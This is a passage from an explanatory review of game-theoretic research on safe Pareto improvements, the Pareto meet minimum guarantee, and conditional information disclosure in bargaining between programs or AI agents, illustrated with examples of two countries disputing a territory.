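The same approach would work for Bobbesia. It could leave the choice of demand to a delegate who values the fallback at −50, the same as war. Whether or not Aliceland joined, the delegate would expect 41 from demanding 80 and 50 from demanding 50, and so would demand 50. This satisfies foreknowledge independence, as long as Bobbesia doesn't pick an especially aggressive delegate.

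The order of the decisions matters because a delegate who dreads the fallback has a reason to restrain the demand, which Bobbesia lacks if it fixes the demand before appointing the delegate. Aliceland might also find it easier to check a delegate's goals than to verify how Bobbesia would have bargained in other circumstances, though DiGiovanni regards this as an open question.

Another reply to the caravan example is that the merchant has made the wrong promise. A promise to treat armed and unarmed bandits alike still allows the caravan to resist both. The merchant should instead work out what the caravan would do if all bandits were armed, and promise that it will do the same when they are unarmed. The bandits have no reason to accept a weaker promise. Kovařík agrees that this promise would solve the problem, but he doesn't see how people could usually make it. When SPIs are common, it may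 be very hard to say what the merchant would have done in a world without them.

Repeated dealings may discourage merchants from resisting. Suppose the bandits come unarmed until a caravan resists and then bring weapons every time. A merchant who resists gets 9 on that trip and 3 on each later one, instead of 4 every time. Resisting gains 5 at first but loses 1 on each later trip, so the merchant does better to give in if more than five later trips follow. This works only if the bandits can recognise the merchant's caravans, and a merchant about to retire still has a reason to resist.

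Kovařík also wonders why people don't already use SPIs if they work. They may do so without realising it, for instance when they settle a quarrel by shouting instead of fighting. DiGiovanni mentions single combat and "counting coup", in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy, as possible precedents that differ from SPIs in important ways. People also find it hard to make commitments that others can verify, and competition law can stand in the way. An SPI is only guaranteed to be safe for those whose payoffs it takes into account, so two companies might both gain by replacing a price war with something milder, but their customers would lose.

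### Judging a program by a crude sign

The argument that nobody will punish renegotiation assumes that agents examine each other's programs in detail. Bobbesia has to see that Aliceland's program will treat it no differently if it refuses the fallback. DiGiovanni reports an objection from James Faville and Lukas Finnveden that agents might instead rely on a much cruder sign, such as whether the other program uses SPIs at all.

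Bobbesia could have a good reason to do this even if it can read the whole program, since an agent that responds to everything it learns can be easier to exploit. If Bobbesia believes that users of SPIs tend to give way, it may demand 80 from all of them, even if Aliceland's program is exactly as tough as before.

The crude sign could also work in Aliceland's favour. Agents that can rely on a fallback among themselves may have become tougher, in which case Bobbesia might demand less from anyone who uses SPIs. The objection shows that the no-punishment assumption can fail, but not how often it will or whom this will hurt.

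Proposition 2 requires players to be certain that there will be no punishment. If Aliceland has doubts, it must weigh the risk against the benefit. If Bobbesia refuses the fallback and raises its demand from 50 to 80 because Aliceland is willing to join, Aliceland loses 51. If Bobbesia joins and would have demanded 80 anyway, Aliceland gains 15. If Aliceland's choice matters only in these two cases, it should join if the second case is more than 3.4 times as likely as the first.

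If war is more destructive, worth −1,000 to each country, and the other numbers stay the same, Aliceland should join whenever the helpful case is more than 1.12 times as likely as the harmful one. Bobbesia would also be more reluctant to raise its demand after refusing the fallback, because it would have to be more than 97 percent sure that Aliceland would give way.

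## What can be guaranteed when agents want different improvements?

Two countries that both want to avoid war can still disagree about what should replace it. Suppose Aliceland would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war over the territory. It proposes a lottery that would give it the same chance of getting the whole territory. Bobbesia proposes a fair coin toss. If a war would do more than 20 in damage to each country, both lotteries are better for both countries than fighting. But if each country accepts only the lottery it proposed, they fight.

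Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. A game often allows many SPIs, and agents who insist on different ones repeat their original conflict. The problem also arises in the version of Chicken where player 2 can concede and player 1 can pay for it. A player who expects more than 3 by default prefers the SPI that adds 1 to every default payoff, while a player who expects less prefers the one that turns a default payoff of v into 0.5v + 2.5. If the players can't agree on an SPI, they play the original game and may crash.

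Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggest that a player could go along with any SPI the others demand, as long as it can't be safely improved further. This avoids a clash, but it lets the others choose the SPI that suits them best. DiGiovanni and colleagues look for a guarantee that requires less compliance.

### The Pareto meet minimum

Their guarantee is a payoff for each player called the Pareto meet minimum (PMM). To find it, list the efficient outcomes and take the lowest payoff that each player gets in any of them. If E is the set of efficient outcomes, player i's PMM payoff is

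uᵢᴾᴹᴹ = the minimum of uᵢ(a) over all a in E.

The name comes from the Pareto meet, the economist Matthew Rabin's term for the set of outcomes that give every player at least this much. The PMM is the worst point in that set. The table gives the PMM for three games from earlier sections:

| Game | Efficient outcomes | PMM | One way to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | Slot 1 (3, 1), slot 2 (1, 3) | 1, 1 | Meet in slot 3 |
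| Costly War game | Every division of the territory | 0, 0 | Leave the territory to nobody |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Bach (4, 1), Stravinsky (2, 2) | 2, 1 | Draw lots between Bach, Stravinsky and splitting up |

Lotteries between the efficient outcomes can also be efficient, but they don't change any of these minimums.

In each of these games, the PMM gives a player what they would get by conceding completely. Bobbesia gets 0 if it hands over the whole territory, and it also gets 0 if the countries clash and fall back to the PMM. DiGiovanni gives this as the rough intuition for why the fallback is safe to offer. If an agent falls back only to outcomes that are no better for its opponent than total surrender, it doesn't reward the opponent for refusing a deal.

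Suppose Aliceland is committed to demanding 80, so Bobbesia can get 20 by accepting. If a clash led to a coin toss for the territory, Bobbesia would refuse, because it would expect 50 from the toss. If a clash leads to the PMM, Bobbesia gets 0 by refusing, so it does better to accept.

This doesn't remove every incentive to bargain harder. In the previous section, even a fallback worth 0 led Bobbesia to raise its demand from 50 to 80, because it had less to lose if Aliceland stood firm. The PMM ensures only that Bobbesia never prefers the fallback to a deal.

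### From a single proposal to a set

The renegotiation programs in the previous section each propose one replacement for a clash, and they fail if the proposals differ. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 could propose slot 3, but this works only if player 2 proposes slot 3 too. Player 1 would also miss out on a better result if player 2 had been willing to accept slot 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program submit a set of acceptable replacements for the clash, each at least as good for both players. The outcomes in both sets form the agreement set. If it is empty, the programs do what they would have done by default. Otherwise, a rule called the selection function picks an outcome from the agreement set that no other outcome in the set Pareto-improves on.

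Suppose player 1 accepts slots 1 and 3. If player 2 accepts slots 2 and 3, they meet in slot 3 and each gets 1. If player 2 accepts all three slots, the agreement set contains slots 1 and 3. Slot 1 is worth (3, 1) and slot 3 is worth (1, 1), so the selection function picks slot 1. Accepting slot 3 therefore protects player 1 somewhat against a stubborn opponent, while player 1 still gets its favourite slot against a more generous one.

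#### Do the players have to agree on the selection function?

The players can disagree about which rule should pick an outcome when the agreement set contains more than one, because one rule might favour player 1 and another player 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to fight over the rule, because a player can make up for an unfavourable one by accepting fewer outcomes. If both players accept only the outcome that the old rule would have picked, every rule picks that outcome.

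The players then need to choose the same rule, as they would a programming language, but neither expects to do better under one rule than another. This assumes that each player expects the other to bargain equally hard under every rule. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* treats this as a reasonable expectation but does not prove it.

### Why the set has to depend on the other program

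Sets alone don't guarantee the PMM, because a player may have a reason to leave it out. Consider a lottery L that picks slot 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise cancels the meeting. It is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to player 1 and 0.6 to player 2. Suppose player 1 accepts slot 1 and L, and is wondering whether to add slot 3:

| Player 2 accepts | Player 1 accepts slot 1 and L | Player 1 always accepts slot 3 too | Player 1 accepts slot 3 only if nothing else matches |
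|---|---|---|---|
| Slots 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Slots 2 and 3, and L | 1.8, 0.6 | 1, 1 if the rule picks slot 3 | 1.8, 0.6 |

Adding slot 3 helps player 1 against an opponent who refuses L, but may lower player 1's payoff from 1.8 to 1 against one who accepts it. If player 1 expects most opponents to accept L, it will leave slot 3 out and get nothing against those who refuse.

The solution is to let player 1's set depend on player 2's program. Player 1 can then accept slot 3 against the opponent in the first row and leave it out against the one in the second. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this conditional set-valued renegotiation. Write Rᵢ for the rule that determines which replacements player i accepts, and a for the outcome of the defaults. Each rule takes the other rule as an input, so the agreement set is

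R₁(R₂, a) ∩ R₂(R₁, a).

Since each rule can examine the other, the players must again use programs that eventually stop.

### The Pareto meet projection

Player 1's new policy is still not good enough for player 2, who gets only 0.6 from L. But player 1 could accept some outcomes that are better for player 2 and no worse for player 1. For example, the players could meet in slot 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise in slot 3. This is worth 1.8 to player 1, the same as L, and 1 to player 2.

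The Pareto meet projection is a general recipe for finding such outcomes. Start from the outcome a that the programs would otherwise reach. Player i's projection contains every outcome a′ that meets two conditions:

- uᵢ(a′) ≥ max{uᵢᴾᴹᴹ, uᵢ(a)}
- uⱼ(a′) = max{uⱼᴾᴹᴹ, uⱼ(a)}

Player i raises the other player's payoff to the PMM if it is below that level, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Player i must do at least as well as before and get at least their own PMM payoff, but may do much better.

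From L, player 1's projection contains the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 anything from 1.8 to 3. Player 2's projection contains the outcomes that give player 1 exactly 1.8 and player 2 anything from 1 to 2.2. The projections share only the payoff pair (1.8, 1), so if both players add their projections, both accept this pair as an improvement on L.

From the clash at (0, 0), player 1's projection runs from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and player 2's from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so they meet at (1, 1), slot 3. In the Costly War game, Aliceland's projection from war runs from (0, 0) to (100, 0) and Bobbesia's from (0, 0) to (0, 100), so they meet at (0, 0). In each case, the players find a common fallback even though neither has accepted an outcome that gives the other more than that fallback does.

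The guarantee requires only that player 1 add their worst outcome in the projection. DiGiovanni and colleagues add the whole projection because a player who accepts that outcome should be happy to accept better ones too.

#### Why not accept more?

Player 1 could also accept a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth (2, 2), which is much better for both players than slot 3. But this might change what player 2 accepts. Suppose that when player 1 accepts only slots 1 and 3, player 2 accepts slot 1, slot 3 or the coin toss, and they meet in slot 1. If player 1 adds the coin toss, player 2 can stop accepting slot 1. The players then toss the coin, which raises player 2's payoff from 1 to 2 and cuts player 1's from 3 to 2.

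The projection is meant to avoid this. It never offers player 2 more than the PMM or what player 2 would have got anyway, so player 2 seems to gain nothing by becoming more selective.

### What Theorem 3 proves

Theorem 3 in the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues turns this into a guarantee. It concerns a subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than their PMM payoff. According to the theorem, if every player adds their projection, the new programs also form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and every player now gets at least their PMM payoff. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

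- Players are certain that nobody will punish them for using this type of program. This is much the same as the no-punishment assumption for ordinary renegotiation programs.
- Players are certain that nobody will punish them for adding their projection. If player 1 adds it, player 2's set may gain outcomes from that projection but otherwise stays the same.
- The selection function is transitive. If you add outcomes to the agreement set that are all at least as good for everybody as the one it would have picked, its new choice must also be at least as good for everybody.
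- The available payoffs vary continuously, for instance because the players can use lotteries, so every projection contains at least one outcome.

The players also have to know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently and be able to verify them.

To see why the theorem holds, take any program player 2 might submit, and suppose player 1 adds the projection of the outcome the players would otherwise reach. If player 2 accepts nothing in the projection, the result stays the same. If player 2 accepts something in it and the players had no agreement before, they now reach an outcome in the projection, which is at least as good for player 1 as the default. If they already had an agreement, the new one is at least as good for both, by transitivity. Player 1 therefore never loses by adding the projection, whatever probabilities player 1 assigns to player 2's programs. The same is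 true for player 2. Once both have added their projections, the two sets always overlap at a point that gives each player at least the PMM.

Transitivity excludes some odd selection functions. Suppose the agreement set contains L, worth (1.8, 0.6), and its mirror image, worth (0.6, 1.8), and the selection function picks L. The players then add an outcome worth (1.8, 1), which makes L inefficient within the set. An intransitive rule might switch to the mirror image, and player 1 would lose 1.2 from an addition that was supposed to be harmless.

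#### Players who are indifferent

The argument shows that adding the projection can't hurt, though it may not help. A player who is certain that the other will accept none of the added outcomes is indifferent between adding them and leaving them out. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume, as they do for ordinary renegotiation, that indifferent players accept more outcomes.

The argument relies heavily on this assumption. Under a similar no-punishment assumption, player 1 also can't lose by adding only slot 1, and player 2 can't lose by adding only slot 2. If both stopped there, they would still fail to meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that such a player has no reason to stop there, since adding the rest of the projection has no downside. They also point out that a player can add the projection first and then ask for more through another program that uses the resulting one as its default.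 This reply is fair if players want every extra chance of agreement. But a player who sees even a small disadvantage in a larger set, such as the effort of checking it, could reasonably leave the projection out.

#### How much protection is this?

The PMM matters most when conflict is far worse than surrender, as in Macé and colleagues' example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the PMM is better for both than annihilation, so the theorem rules out annihilation as their expected result. If war in the Costly War game were worth −1,000 to each country instead of −50, the guarantee would still be 0 each.

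The guarantee is less impressive when conflict is mild, since two countries that each get 0 have wasted a territory worth 100. It also covers only average payoffs, so war can still happen. The countries could reach (0, 0) by leaving the territory to nobody, but a coin toss between an equal split and the original war also gives each an average of 0. If war is worth −1,000 to each, a lottery with a 1 in 21 chance of war and otherwise an equal split also averages 0. Countries that want to rule out war need a fallback that doesn't include it.

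### Why the players may get no more than this

Two countries able to agree on (0, 0) may still fail to agree on something better, such as an equal split, because each may expect the other to give way. Suppose Aliceland is almost sure that, after a clash, Bobbesia's program will hold out for half if Aliceland's program would ever concede half, and will otherwise let Aliceland take everything. Conceding half is then worth about 50 to Aliceland, and never conceding it is worth about 100. So Aliceland adds its projection, which gives Bobbesia 0, and accepts nothing more generous to Bobbesia.

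If Bobbesia has the mirror image of these beliefs, it also accepts nothing more generous than its own projection. The sets then overlap only at (0, 0). Both countries are wrong about each other, as they were when they made their all-or-nothing demands, but failing to agree now harms them much less.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that several rounds of renegotiation may not solve this, even if the players have to make some progress in every round. In their example, each player expects the other to become steadily more generous and to offer almost everything in the last round. Each therefore offers as little as possible in the meantime. With ten rounds, two countries could each raise their offer by 0.1 per round and finish with 1 each, out of a possible 100.

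They prove that this can happen with any number of rounds, and that the players' final gains over the PMM can be as small as you like. The proof covers games in which the players can't all get their best payoff together and an outcome that gives one player their best payoff leaves the others below theirs. It doesn't show that players will usually do this badly. Players with more accurate beliefs about each other could do much better, but the assumptions of Theorem 3 don't guarantee that accuracy.

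### Finnveden's objection

Theorem 3 depends on player 2 not responding to the projection by becoming more selective. The original argument for this was that, if player 2's set is held fixed, the projection adds nothing that is better for player 2 and worse for player 1. Lukas Finnveden objected that player 2 doesn't have to keep the same set.

The Scheduling Game shows how this could go wrong. After a clash, player 1 accepts slot 1 and player 2 has to decide whether to accept it too:

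| Player 2's program | Player 1 accepts only slot 1 | Player 1 always offers slot 3 as a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts slot 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Refuses slot 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without the fallback, player 2 loses 1 by refusing slot 1. With it, player 2 gets 1 either way, so they lose nothing by refusing, and may even hope that some opponents will respond by offering slot 2. The refusal lowers player 1's payoff from 3 to 1, so player 1 may regret offering the fallback.

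The PMM is supposed to be safe because it gives the other side no more than it would get by surrendering completely. But here player 2 was about to surrender completely, so even an equally good alternative removes its reason to surrender. DiGiovanni accepts the objection, noting that the procedure offers its fallback to anyone who uses this type of program, however aggressively they renegotiate. In the April 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni writes that the algorithm should be reworked because an unconditional fallback invites exploitation.

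The theorem still holds as stated because it assumes that nobody will respond in this way, but the objection undermines the reason for believing that assumption. If player 1 thinks player 2 might refuse slot 1 because of the fallback, the theorem no longer shows that player 1 should offer it.

#### A conditional fallback

The proposed fix makes the fallback depend on how player 2 responds to it. Player 1 would accept slot 3 only if the offer doesn't make player 2's program more selective. If player 2 would have accepted slot 1 without the fallback but refuses it with the fallback, player 1 withdraws slot 3 and both get 0, so player 2 has a reason to keep accepting slot 1. If player 2 would have refused slot 1 even without the fallback, player 1 still offers slot 3 and each gets 1.

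As described, this condition covers only changes that player 2's program makes after reading player 1's. It would not cover a player 2 who expected the fallback and wrote a program that refuses slot 1 from every opponent, because that program treats player 1 the same with or without the offer. This is the moral hazard from the previous section, and the repair would need something like foreknowledge independence to prevent it.

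The repair is also unfinished. In a note added to the post by Macé and colleagues, its author calls the idea promising but is not very confident that it works. The agenda describes it as apparently straightforward but still in need of formal confirmation. Macé and colleagues updated the post on 4 July 2026 to tone down some of their claims. The post originally called the assumptions about players' beliefs "mild" and now calls them "arguably strong". According to the updated post, the paper's author still hopes to write a corrected version.

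### Guarantees for players who know each other's strategies

Rabin had already obtained a similar guarantee in 1994, in a model of communication before a game. As Macé and colleagues explain, he showed that players in a bargaining problem get at least their PMM payoffs in equilibrium, where each player knows the others' strategies exactly. Vasco Santos reached a similar result in 2000.

In the Costly War game, a country that correctly predicts the other's demand can always yield, so it never has to accept a payoff below 0. Theorem 3 is meant to give the same protection to players who predict each other wrongly, but it requires conditional commitments and the contested no-punishment assumptions.

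### Bargaining with someone who has a different idea of fairness

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky considers a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma where two players get (12, 12) if they always cooperate and (8, 8) if they never do. Suppose you think (12, 12) is fair, but the other player thinks (11, 13) is. Accepting (11, 13) rewards people for claiming that a split in their favor is fair, but if you refuse every compromise, you both get 8.

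Yudkowsky suggests accepting something like (10, 11). You both get less than you would under your standard of fairness, which would have given the other player 12. Nobody can then profit by adopting a self-serving standard to exploit you. More generally, he recommends accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than in the deal you consider fair. You could prepare a list such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), in which each step is worse for both players and more unfair to you. If the other player does the same from their own starting point, the two lists may meet.

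In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule in which each player gets what the other considers fair for them. In Yudkowsky's example, you get 11 and the other player gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). In the earlier dispute, where Aliceland wanted a split of (70, 30) and Bobbesia wanted (50, 50), the rule gives Aliceland 50 and Bobbesia 30, which wastes 20 but avoids war. If each country thinks it deserves everything, each gets 0, which is the PMM.

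A weakness of Armstrong's rule is that a player's standard affects only the other player's payoff. A spiteful player can claim to deserve everything and hurt the other without losing anything, and a player who wants concessions can threaten to do the same. One commenter therefore preferred Yudkowsky's version, where a more selfish standard also lowers its owner's payoff. The commenter thought that this penalty could shrink towards zero, bringing the result close to Armstrong's, if the players were intelligent enough and could read each other's decision procedures perfectly. With less trust, a larger penalty is safer but wastes more.

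*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalised and generalised Yudkowsky's proposal by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited. Macé and colleagues note that Yudkowsky's procedure also guarantees the PMM if everyone uses it. He doesn't prove that each player would choose to use it, which Theorem 3 is meant to establish.

#### Refusing some of the time

An agent can also discourage unfair demands by accepting them only some of the time, at random. Suppose Aliceland thinks a fair share for Bobbesia is 50, but Bobbesia demands 60. If a refusal leaves both with 0, Aliceland can accept with a probability just below 5/6. Bobbesia then expects slightly less than 5/6 × 60 = 50, so it would do better to ask for 50. If Bobbesia still demands 60 because it sincerely believes it deserves that much, the countries reach a deal about five times in six. Always refusing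 would also discourage the demand, but Aliceland would get nothing whenever Bobbesia made it anyway.

In general, let F be the share that Aliceland considers fair for Bobbesia, D the share that Bobbesia demands, and d Bobbesia's payoff after a refusal. The demand doesn't pay if Aliceland accepts with a probability p that satisfies

p < (F − d) / (D − d).

The limit depends on how bad a refusal is for Bobbesia:

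| Bobbesia demands | Limit if refusal means war (−50) | Limit if refusal leads to the PMM (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 91% | 83% |
| 80 | 77% | 62.5% |
| 100 | 67% | 50% |

In the previous section, Aliceland accepted a demand for 80 with probability 0.7, which is below the first limit but above the second.

Aliceland can benefit from the fallback if it adjusts its policy. At the limit for a demand of 60, it expects about 31.8 when refusal means war and 33.3 when refusal leads to the PMM, while Bobbesia expects 50 in both cases. Aliceland has to refuse more often with the fallback, but it loses much less each time. As before, Bobbesia has to know the policy before it chooses its demand. If both countries commit to their demands at once, neither is free to accept the other's.

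Aliceland also has to know what a refusal is worth to Bobbesia. Yudkowsky warns that this includes the other side's losses and alternatives, because a seemingly worse deal doesn't deter someone who can get the rest elsewhere. Suppose Aliceland thinks war is worth −50 to Bobbesia when it is really worth −20. If Aliceland accepts a demand for 60 about 91 percent of the time, Bobbesia expects nearly 53, so it gains by making the unfair demand.

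## What changes when each side has private information?

Bobbesia could try to correct Aliceland's mistake by announcing that it has little to lose from a war. But a Bobbesia with a lot to lose would gain by making the same announcement, so Aliceland has no reason to believe it. Private information is anything relevant that one player knows and the other doesn't, such as its own strength or costs. Fearon lists it as an explanation for war, and it can cause a war even if both sides estimate the odds correctly.

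### A war that both sides could have avoided

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example from the political scientists Slantchev and Tarar. Aliceland offers Bobbesia a share of a territory worth 100 (the numbers here are illustrative). If Bobbesia refuses, they fight a war in which each side loses 10 and the winner takes the whole territory. Bobbesia wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only Bobbesia knows how strong its army is, and Aliceland believes there is a 25 percent chance that it is strong.

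A strong Bobbesia expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war, so it accepts any offer of at least 60. A weak one accepts anything from 20 upwards. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first:

| Aliceland's offer | Bobbesia is weak (75%) | Bobbesia is strong (25%) | Aliceland's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Deal: 40, 60 | Deal: 40, 60 | 40 |
| 20 | Deal: 80, 20 | War: 20, 60 | 65 |

Aliceland offers 20, and if Bobbesia is strong, they fight. Both would have preferred a deal that gave Bobbesia 70 and Aliceland 30. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) explain in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, that Aliceland makes the low offer whenever it thinks the probability of a strong army is low enough, which with these numbers means below two thirds.

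Bobbesia could invite inspectors to count its army. If the inspectors learned nothing else, a strong Bobbesia would lose nothing by letting them in, and Aliceland would offer it 60. Since a strong Bobbesia would agree to inspection, Aliceland could infer from a refusal that Bobbesia was weak. Economists call this unravelling.

But suppose the inspectors would also discover which of two sites is Bobbesia's weak point. In a sneak attack on the right site, Aliceland would gain 5 and Bobbesia would lose 15. In an attack on the wrong one, Aliceland would lose 10. Without an inspection, Aliceland would have to guess and would lose 2.5 on average, so it wouldn't attack. After an inspection, it would attack the right site. A strong Bobbesia would then get 60 − 15 = 45, which is less than the 60 it expects from war, so it refuses the inspection. A weak Bobbesia also refuses, so Aliceland can't infer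 from a refusal whether Bobbesia is strong or weak.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A mediator or a cleverer negotiating procedure may not be able to help. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known result of this kind in 1983. They considered a seller with one indivisible object and a buyer, each of whom privately knows what the object is worth to them. Their theorem assumes that both care only about their expected gain in money. It also assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere within a known range, and that the ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a sale would be worthwhile. Under these conditions, no procedure can meet all of the following requirements:

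- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Neither side can gain by misreporting their value if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else puts in money.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A procedure that produces a sale exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's would have to give each side, on average, the whole gain from trade to keep both honest about their values. Together they would receive twice what the trade creates, so someone else would have to pay the difference. Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this example produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25.

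The theorem doesn't directly cover the war example, where only Bobbesia has a secret, but a similar problem arises. Suppose a mediator asks Bobbesia how strong it is and then proposes a division that always prevents war. A strong Bobbesia must get at least 60. A weak one can claim to be strong, so it must get at least 60 too. This leaves Aliceland with at most 40, but Aliceland would expect 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50 from going to war, so it will reject any such procedure unless someone can check Bobbesia's claim.

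### Disclosing only to those who commit

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Bobbesia admits the inspectors if and only if Aliceland has committed to offering a share that depends on what they find and to leaving the weak point alone. In their version, the share matches Bobbesia's chance of winning, so Bobbesia gets 70 if it is strong and 30 if it is weak. A weak Bobbesia would like to claim 70, but the inspection would reveal that it is weak.

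In the general model, each player submits a commitment device that decides which of the other players will learn the player's private information and how the player will act. As with the divorcing couple's lawyers, both decisions depend on the identity of the devices the others have submitted, which avoids circularity. If everyone submits the agreed device, they all disclose their information and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the others share their information only among themselves and punish that player as severely as they can.

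DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these devices. Let tⱼ be player j's private information, xⱼ(tⱼ) the payoff j then expects from the agreement, and τ the others' punishment policy. The agreement must satisfy

xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ the most that j can expect against τ, given tⱼ,

for every player j and every possible tⱼ. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that the players can produce and that meet this condition. They include every efficient outcome that gives each player at least what they could expect under punishment.

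Forges had already proved a folk theorem for conditional commitments without disclosure in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). Her theorem also requires that nobody can gain by pretending to have different private information. The 70/30 agreement does not meet this requirement, because a weak Bobbesia would pretend to be strong. Verified disclosure removes the requirement.

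The folk theorem doesn't determine which agreement the countries should choose. The 70/30 agreement gives Aliceland 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 70 = 60 on average, less than the 65 it expected from its low offer. This agreement is an equilibrium only because Bobbesia would respond to any other device by refusing every offer, which would leave Aliceland with 50. Another equilibrium gives Bobbesia 62 if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. Nobody then does worse than under the low offer, but Bobbesia would prefer the 70/30 agreement. The countries could still clash if they submit devices for different agreements.

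### A program that checks before it discloses

These devices, like the copy-matching program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, work only with exact copies of themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that responds to how other programs behave. It extends Oesterheld's program, which usually simulates its opponent but sometimes cooperates without doing so. Cooper and colleagues note that with two players the programs are very similar, except that the new one plays its part of an agreement where Oesterheld's cooperates, and punishes where Oesterheld's defects.

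The new program has to make two decisions. In outline, they work like this:

- **Whether to disclose.** The program simulates the other program and discloses if that program discloses too and acts as agreed. With a small probability ε, it discloses without checking.
- **How to act.** The program first checks whether the other program discloses, and punishes it if not. It then usually checks that the other program would carry out its part of the agreement before carrying out its own. With probability ε, it skips this second check.

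Each simulated program may start further simulations. A shared source of random numbers makes all the programs at the same depth skip their checks together, and the simulations end once this happens at two depths in a row. The programs have no access to their own depth, so none can be written to cheat only in the real game.

If both players submit this program, they always carry out the agreement. A player who submits something else can gain at most

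u[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1],

where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 100, this is about 11 when ε is 5 percent and about 2 when ε is 1 percent. But a smaller ε also means more simulation. On average, it takes 420 levels to get two unchecked ones in a row when ε is 5 percent, and 10,100 levels when ε is 1 percent. The number of simulations can grow exponentially with depth, so the program shows that conditional disclosure is possible in principle but is far from a practical design.

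It also depends on strong assumptions about what the players can verify. A player may keep its information secret but can't lie about it. Each player must know that the program it has read controls the other side's behaviour. Reading the program must also not reveal the secret too early, which is difficult to ensure if an AI system's strategy and private information are mixed in the same neural network.

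DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping each agent's strategy code separate from its private information. Alternatively, two AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what both agents' devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities that their model requires. They also doubted that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated.

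### Replacing war with a lottery

The 70/30 agreement gives each country the share it would expect from a lottery with the same odds as the war. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention this kind of lottery as an example of an SPI. If both countries know that Bobbesia is strong, they can draw lots for the territory, with a 70 percent chance for Bobbesia and 30 percent for Aliceland. Aliceland's expected payoff rises from 20 to 30 and Bobbesia's from 60 to 70, because each avoids losing 10 by fighting. Even a country that dislikes risk should prefer the lottery to war, since its chance of getting the territory is the same in both.

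The countries need to agree on the odds, though. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each will ask for 60 percent of the lottery tickets. Whether they can compromise depends on the cost of war:

| Cost of war to each | What each expects from war | Aliceland's chance in a lottery that both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | None |
| 10 | 50 | Exactly 50%, but neither expects to gain |
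| 20 | 40 | Anything from 40% to 60% |

The countries' expectations add up to 120 percent, so the savings from avoiding war must make up for the extra 20 percentage points. Even then, the countries may still insist on different lotteries.

Conditional disclosure can help if each country is overconfident because it knows only about its own strengths. It may not help if the countries interpret the same facts differently, which Macé and colleagues think even very capable agents might do.

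### Simulating the war instead

The countries could instead commit to settling any clash with a simulated war, an SPI that DiGiovanni calls simulated conflict. They don't have to agree on who would win. If each country would lose 10 by fighting and thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, it expects 50 from a real war and 60 from an accurate simulation, so both can accept the simulation.

But they do have to agree on the simulation. An accurate one requires information about each side's forces, plans and weak points, which Bobbesia wanted to hide. The countries could enter this information into a sealed system that reveals only the winner, but each would have to trust that the other's information was true and complete. They would also have to trust the model and any random draws it makes. If Aliceland suspects that the model underrates its navy and gives Aliceland only a 45 percent chance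 of winning, it will prefer to fight. So the countries could end up arguing over the model instead of the odds.

The commitment must also bind the loser, because a country that loses the simulation gets nothing but may still think it would get 50 from a real war.

### Single combat and counting coup

DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, in which one champion from each side fights while the armies watch. This can save many lives, but a duel may not have the same odds as a battle. A strong Bobbesia with an average champion would expect 50 from a duel and 60 from a war, so it would refuse the duel. The losing army may also ignore the result. In the biblical story of David and Goliath, Goliath promises that the Philistines will serve the Israelites if he loses, but when David kills him, the Philistines run away and the Israelites pursue them.

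Counting coup, the other precedent, resembles simulated conflict in that a warrior could touch an enemy instead of killing him. But this usually happened during real fighting, and it earned the warrior honour without settling a dispute on terms both sides had accepted beforehand.

### Does the PMM guarantee still hold?

The PMM guarantee assumes that players know each other's payoffs. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues believe it would be straightforward to extend their results to private information. In a footnote, they suggest using conditional disclosure, but they don't give a proof, and none appears to have been published since.

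Disclosure would be useful because private information can make a fallback bad for one player. In the Scheduling Game, slot 3 is a good fallback because it is worth 1 to each player. But if player 2 secretly has another appointment at that time and values the slot at −1, the fallback is worse for player 2 than no meeting. Programs that disclosed the players' true payoffs could look for a different fallback.

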